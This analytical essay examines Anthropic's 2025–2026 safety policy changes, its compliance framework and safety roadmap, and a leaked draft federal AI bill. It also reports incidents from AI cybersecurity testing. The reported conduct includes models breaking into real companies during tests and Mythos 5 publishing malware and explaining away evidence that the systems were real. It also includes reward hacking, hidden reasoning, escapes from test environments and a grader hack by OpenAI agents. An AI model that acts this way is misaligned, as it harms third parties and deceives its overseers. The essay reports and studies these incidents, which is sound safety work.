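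On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new exception covered all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model's weights for money. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

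### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, but added that establishing this was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic still published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

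Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table compares its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) with version 3.0, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the 2024 policy's main promise word for word.

| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
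| If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Anthropic holds the model back | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations |
| If a close rival is careless | The promise stands unless Anthropic revises the policy | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the average 2018 to 2024 pace into one year, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, Anthropic must at least match those competitors' precautions before it goes ahead.

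Anthropic still commits to slowing down when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable, but only if it is well ahead or all its closest rivals are careful. The commitment does not cover a close race that includes a careless company, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back most. Anthropic wrote that such a race had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic added a weaker commitment to match competitors' safeguards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided that this would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than it was for the competitor. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so. In a race to the top, one would expect a rival to respond to Anthropic in much the same way, copying only the safeguards that are practical for it to adopt.

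### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the public's safety depends on what all developers do, so if one stops while the others carry on, the least careful of them sets the pace. It also said the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence over the industry.

The thresholds had caused trouble too. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

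The safeguards for the higher levels seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable governments. RAND said that standard of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic had expected to need governments' help at this stage, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth.

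Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but that this would have violated the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, since few outsiders would have noticed a weak definition in a technical appendix. The competitive argument is less complete. It explains why Anthropic might need to abandon its promise in a bad enough race, but by Anthropic's own account that race had not begun.

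### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise with duties to explain itself. It must publish a risk report every three to six months covering what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for instance, includes a long argument that its models are unlikely to be hiding dangerous abilities or aims, and a list of ways that argument could be wrong.

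The reports must cover some unreleased Anthropic models, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. Once Anthropic decides that a new internal model must be covered, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime.

Anthropic may argue in a report that its own models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If a rival already sells a model that helps hackers, one more such model from Anthropic might make few additional attacks possible. But every company can say the same about the others, so the industry could become very dangerous without any company judging itself responsible. When the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe what it has done to warn the public,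 and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For other reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision.

Outside review became compulsory, but only for reports that cover a highly capable model and from which Anthropic has cut so much that public readers cannot judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, and they must have no financial stake in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot stop a release, though they can embarrass the company by disagreeing with it.

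### The roadmap and its results

Anthropic also had to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It hoped the prospect of failing in public would push its departments to work together on tasks that bring in no money. It logs every change.

One goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme with hundreds of participants. It wanted to have an internal method by January 2027 that found more substantial weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers than all the participants combined.

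*Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of finished and abandoned goals, lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic built an automated system and gave it the same eight questions it had given bounty hunters between April and September. For each question, entrants had to find a way past three successive generations of the biological classifiers, for a total of 24 contests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

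This is a concrete result, and it came almost three months early. However, Anthropic set and graded the test itself, and the comparison it reported covered only biological weapons. A criminal group or government that built a similar automated attacker could search for weaknesses just as fast, so the benefit depends on how quickly Anthropic can fix what its own system finds.

A second goal, due on 1 October, was about whether Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's written principles for the model. Anthropic planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with those principles and to thoroughly test its own arguments that its models behave as intended. It ran the data check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It tested its arguments less extensively than planned. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which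 goals would be most useful. That left the roadmap with no dated goal under alignment, the work of making sure that models do not cause harm on their own initiative. In the same roadmap, Anthropic said that AI might fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic also moved one security deadline from May to September to work on more urgent protections. Outsiders know about these slips only because Anthropic recorded them. But the log shows that such goals do little to constrain the company, since it can postpone or retire one whenever it thinks its staff have more important work.

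### Later versions and the threshold for AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified what it meant by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts only a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities as a whole. AI might double researchers' productivity, for example by writing their code, but the pace of progress would rise by much less if their experiments were still limited by the same scarce chips. Anthropic said that this did not significantly change the policy, but the bar is now higher for anyone who had read the February text as counting a doubling in researchers' productivity. Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best, even if the policy did not require it.

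Version 3.2, at the end of April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and required the trust's approval of Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 followed in May and July. The August risk report's list of policy changes since the previous report includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the sentence about not committing unilaterally, and it was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

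Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold for AI research and might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news digest *Anthropic* (2026). Eight days later it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. The evaluation group METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

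Under the February wording, Anthropic would have to delay at this point only if it was clearly ahead or its rivals were all careful. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic can evidently still restrain itself, but because it chose this pause, it can also end it whenever it likes.

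### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic wrote a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It released the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major company to do so, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic would respond to an incident. Anthropic also lists the framework among the documents it uses to address New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

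The framework and the RSP cover different dangers. Version 3.0 of the RSP uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. This is a much higher threshold than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53 or the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 definition. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but not under the RSP.

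California can fine Anthropic for breaking its compliance framework, whereas the RSP is voluntary. Anthropic may change the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When Anthropic introduced the framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It announced this openly and at length, but the law does not require companies to include their voluntary promises in their compliance frameworks.

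Critics have charged that nothing in the framework is binding for models that Anthropic uses only internally. These models can be dangerous well before they go on sale. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before it sold one to the public, and a model that writes code for its successors has opportunities for sabotage that a customer's chatbot lacks.

The law largely contradicts the broadest version of the charge. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must follow what it describes. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. But SB 53 alone does not give critics a rule that would stop Anthropic's own researchers from using a dangerous model, because it sets no level of danger at which a company must end internal use. If a framework describes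 only testing and monitoring, the company is bound only to test and monitor.

The July version of the constitution goal, which was voluntary, also let the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary internal use of a new model before Anthropic had finished auditing its behaviour. Anthropic said the officer would usually do so.

### Whether the rewrite weakened safety

The critics' best argument is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive. Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards added a few percent to the running costs of some models. It dropped the promise when the next safeguards looked too expensive and its tests could no longer rule out the need for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy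 v3* that almost nothing left in the policy would meaningfully constrain a release.

The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, because Anthropic's most expensive commitment now depends on what its rivals do. If every frontier company adopted the same rule, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful, and none would have to go first. GovAI raised the related worry that rivals would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies.

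Defenders of the new version can reply that the old promise would have failed when it was most needed. Nobody knew how to build the security that the highest levels seemed to require, so Anthropic would eventually have had to stop indefinitely, rewrite the policy in a crisis or pretend to have complied. Stopping would have protected the public only if the other companies stopped too. GovAI gave Anthropic credit for being honest about these limits. The company must also say publicly in its risk reports when it thinks its models are dangerous, even if it plans to proceed. Under the old rules, its staff could spend their time arguing over whether a model had technically crossed a line.

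The defenders are right that Anthropic could not have kept the old promise in every situation, but that is a better argument for adding an exception than for removing the promise. Anthropic could have kept its duty to hold back as the normal rule and set it aside, publicly and with reasons, when a less careful company was close to building a more capable model. It had pointed towards something like this in its earlier warning about rivals.

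Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only once it has good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models or their safety measures. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often not have enough information to tell. In that case it can now go ahead, whereas the old rule required it to wait until its own safeguards were ready.

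## Growth, incidents and the call to slow down, summer 2026 to early October

Anthropic was expanding quickly while it loosened these commitments. The first four of Calvin's nine complaints, as Mowshowitz lists them, concern that expansion: an in-house team for custom chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, a figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and massive use of Anthropic's own computing to speed up AI research. Amodei later replied that all four were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He made that call on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic discovered over the summer that its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

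### Chips, computing and AI-led research

Most AI companies buy or rent chips designed by others. With its own chip team, a company can fit the hardware to its models and depend less on suppliers. Designing a chip takes years, so the investment makes sense only for a company that expects to need enormous amounts of computing for a long time. Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers of its existing models, so the investment doesn't prove that it wants to race.

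Spread evenly over ten years, the computing deals would cost $50 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay bills of that size, which probably makes slowing down harder than it would have been a few years ago. How much harder depends on how much of the money it must pay whatever happens, which is not clear from the headline total.

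The 26% figure is difficult to interpret without knowing what counts as a task and what counts as leading one. A task could be an hour's bug fix or a month-long experiment, and a person might check every step of Claude's work or none. If these tasks took up 26% of the working time in AI development and Claude now finished them instantly, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so development would go about 35% faster. That is well short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which would require 50% by the same calculation. This estimate leaves out any extra work that nobody would have had time for without Claude, but it is generous in assuming that Claude needs no time and no help.

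Computing that Anthropic uses for research cannot serve paying customers, and some of that research is about safety. Calvin objected to the part that speeds up AI development, because it leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, with less and less human work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic's use of computing for research is therefore harder to reconcile with his call for a slowdown than the chips or the computing deals are.

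### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *30th July 2026* (Willison, 2026), they were trying to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Amodei wrote that the agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and had tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

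Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three break-ins. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

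### What Claude did

All the break-ins happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on testing, had built the exercises. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

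Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In every run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic did not mention in July that the model had also deleted records, but added this later.

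In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for new programmers at a fictional company. One step was to install a piece of software from PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. The software didn't exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious program under that name so that the fictional company would install it.

To publish anything, Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and getting an email address required a phone number. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Its program stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new Python software for malware. Mythos 5 stole credentials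 from the scanner and used them to get into the company's database.

Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the whole environment was staged.

An unreleased research model also could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It stopped on its own after detecting that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise.

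Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. In August it found a fourth case, which it disclosed on 9 September (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and broken into outside systems. Anthropic didn't know about this when it published its February report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. After finding the fourth case, it ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A month later, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed more misconduct during testing.

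### A second explanation

In July Anthropic blamed the setup more than the models. It argued that the models had reasonably believed what the instructions told them, and that the newest one had stopped when it learned the truth. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both a security failure and two faults in the models. The company's full assessment of 9 September went further, and the table compares it with the July account.

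| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | Three | Four |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | Misaligned behaviour as well as a faulty setup |
| Mythos 5's view of its surroundings | It convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Its actions fitted a model that knew it was on the real internet |
| Why the research model stopped | Possibly because more advanced models respond better | Possibly luck |

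Anthropic had changed its mind mainly because of what it calls resampling. Its researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, altered the evidence and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model without changing the outcome in advance, it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic had cited that model's restraint in July as a reason for cautious optimism.

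The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the original had seen, without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the original interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls this fault biased reasoning and the other recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

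This evidence is better than Anthropic's July evidence, which relied on the models' written reasoning. The company conceded that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Resampling depends on what a model does, so a misleading explanation matters less. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that its statements did not match its internal state, but found only weak ones.

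Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It accepted that its target was real but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. The model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may exaggerate the danger. It may also understate the danger if the models behave well partly because they can tell a test from real work.

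Anthropic thinks this conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But the trusted organisations that use Mythos 5 also run it without the cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still preparing rules for those organisations.

### The letter to Congress

Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the break-ins were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned ...". Calvin included the letter in his list and noted that Anthropic had later walked it back.

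Half of that sentence is fairly well supported. Even in September, Anthropic had found no sign that any of the models had a goal other than finishing its exercise, and none had tried to hide what it did. If "misaligned goals" means secret aims of the model's own, the letter was consistent with the evidence. But a model can pursue the goal its developer gave it and still be misaligned, if it does so in ways its developer would never accept. The phrase "rather than" presented the two causes to lawmakers as alternatives, although both were present.

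This can happen in the way that a locksmith's apprentice might end up breaking into a house. The apprentice is practising on the doors of an empty training building and has heard that everything inside the fence is part of the course. Somebody has left the gate open, so the apprentice wanders out, picks the lock of a house across the road, sees family photographs on the wall and starts on the bedroom door. Either a closed gate or an apprentice who stopped at the photographs would have prevented the burglary. The instructor is to blame for the open gate, but most people would still hesitate to give this apprentice tools.

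The remedy depends on whether the fault lay only in the test setup or also in the model. Anthropic could correct the setup with sealed networks, clearer instructions and live monitoring, and it said it had done so. A reckless model needs different training, and until it gets it, the model will have the same tendency wherever people use it. If the test environment was the whole problem, Congress might need only standards for testing companies. If the model was also at fault, lawmakers had a stronger reason to consider powers to hold models back, which Anthropic had requested in June.

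Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported, on 4 August, that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot have been the cause in that case, and the misconfiguration was an incomplete explanation for the incidents as a whole.

### Cheating during training

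Anthropic suspects that part of the trouble began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards good results. If a task has a flaw, the model can learn that cheating earns rewards. For example, a coding task might reward any code that passes its tests, including code that only tampers with them.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun gaming its rewards and addressing notes to imaginary reviewers. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning in some training runs, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

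In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Those decisions slowed Anthropic in a close race. They were also partly ordinary quality control, because customers do not want a model that cheats either.

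To find out what flawed tasks could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To please a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to flawed tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that such tasks caused the break-ins. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which had not become more common during the training runs it examined.

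One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Other new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and interview employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information.

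### Two researchers leave

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he was worried about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI could do. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon gave up his equity when he left, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That made his sincerity hard to doubt, but it is little evidence that he was right.

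Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply fits the strategy's promise of openness, because few companies would tolerate it. But it is also awkward to ask rivals to copy such openness, since a company can publish excellent reports on a danger and still not know how to remove it.

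Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about ten days before Coxon's announcement, and Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that AI companies were racing to build superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than any human, and that humanity might not survive. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

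Benton's explanation contradicts the race to the top more directly than Coxon's. "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety," he wrote, because falling behind would hurt them too much. Amodei accepts that competition can do this, but argues that a careful company can make it push companies toward safety instead. Benton had worked on safety at Anthropic and concluded that he could do more good outside it. The two departures show that people the strategy depends on can reach the opposite conclusion from Amodei's, but they are too few to show that Anthropic was losing its appeal to safety researchers.

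Coxon's post went viral. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown.

### The first pacing essay

PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's announcement. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had already endorsed coordinated pacing on 31 August, and some of its leaders and many employees had signed a public letter asking for it.

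Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he thought an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could be catastrophic. He feared that in six to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to act as though the attack had been its own.

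He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access close to that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
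2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would let outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, which matters because no company will hold back for long if it suspects that the others are cheating. The slowdown comes only in the second step, which depends on the other companies. The essay therefore kept the central idea of the February policy, that Anthropic would not promise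 to hold back alone in a close race with a careless rival.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for these dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show the behaviour researchers need to understand. He now believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided companies used it to work on alignment.

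He did not quantify that reduction, but one can estimate how much slowing would be needed. If models would reach a critical level in 12 months at the current pace, gaining one more year means halving the pace, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. If the level is only six months away, the pace has to fall to a third for one extra year and to a fifth for two. If the critical level is similar to the group of agents that Amodei feared within six to 12 months, cuts this severe would be necessary. He also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", which could be true even at a third of the current pace if the pace had recently risen as much as he said. But companies that had just signed very large computing deals would notice the slowdown.

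The essay's critics asked who should control the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but did not think the AI industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares, had barely managed two profitable quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

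A leading company would gain something from an agreed slowdown, since its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Amodei presented coordination as a way for companies to gain time without giving up their commercial advantage. But his plan was not purely self-regulation, because it relied on governments to compel other companies and to make the agreements lawful. Karpf's objection applies best to the part Anthropic could carry out alone, because a company that lets in embedded evaluators can also ask them to leave until a law requires them.

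### "You can't do safety from second place"

Calvin next objected to the remark "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His list attributes it to Anthropic without naming a speaker. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better.

Taken literally, the remark is wrong. METR does safety work without building frontier models, and Anthropic was a young company that wasn't leading the industry when it published the interpretability research that Amodei credits with influencing its rivals. A more charitable reading is that a company in second place has less influence over the rest of the industry, which is close to what Amodei has argued for years. Even so, the remark fits badly with his September essay. If Anthropic can protect people only while it leads, it can never safely slow down unless every company behind it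 does too, and each of those companies could give the same reason for trying to overtake it.

Early in October Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, advised people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. If many of them did, the race to the top would be much weaker, because rivals copy Anthropic's practices partly to compete for such people.

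The summer's events also give those people a reason to stay. Anthropic's employees found break-ins that the victims had missed, and in less than six weeks they overturned their company's explanation. An outsider would have needed access to the transcripts, the models and the staff to do the same, and METR had that access because Anthropic agreed to give it.

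## The leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill, October 2026

In June, Anthropic asked Congress for a law that could keep dangerous models off the market. On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of such a law, which Anthropic had written and shown to congressional offices. AI safety advocates spent the weekend attacking the draft because they thought it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

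Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In a statement carried by Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said the bill represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which it had published in June.

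After the criticism began, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft more modestly. He wrote on X that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had put it into legislative language for a few offices already working on the subject. The draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to turn into law.

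Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company circulates what it is asking for, not its ideal law. He still took the draft as a bad sign because it showed roughly what compromise Anthropic could live with. It also mattered as an opening offer, because lawmakers who want light regulation will bargain down from whatever the most safety-minded company proposes.

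### From an evaluator's report to a court order

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify their own qualifications, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The company being assessed could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

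Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington, because it could not order the company to do anything itself. It would have to make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Judges often accept a specialist agency's reasonable view of a technical matter, but this wording rules that out. A judge would have to decide personally whether, for example, a model's advice on viruses would help an attacker. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

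The court could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company sells a model to 30 million people, and an evaluator finds a way of wording requests that gets past the model's biology safeguards. The model then gives expert help with making a virus more contagious. The evaluator estimates a 5% chance that within a year somebody will use this help to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people.

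The evaluator tells Commerce within three days, and Commerce goes to court. The possible harm is large enough and has a cause listed in the draft, so the dispute is over whether it is imminent. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year, ten times the number in the draft's threshold. But a 5% chance over a year is about 0.4% in any given month, and nobody can name an attacker, so a judge could reasonably decide that the attack is not imminent. The petition would then fail, and the company could keep selling the model.

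Suppose the police raid a flat and find instructions from the model, half the necessary equipment and messages to other members of a group. Commerce can then point to specific people with a specific plan, and the court would probably block the model. The procedure therefore works best once an attack is under way, when blocking the model achieves least because the group may already have the help it needed.

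A judge who found imminence difficult to judge would still have to consider the harm an order would do. If the model earns $400 million a month, suspending it for a month would cost the company that much and interrupt the work of 30 million people. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would be unlikely to overlook that harm, since it is the reason for the petition, and American courts normally weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction. Still, the company's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately mentioned only the harm from an order.

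The procedure might also never start. Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, and the company would choose the evaluator. If that evaluator never tried the dangerous wording, Commerce would have nothing to take to court.

### The FRONTIER Act

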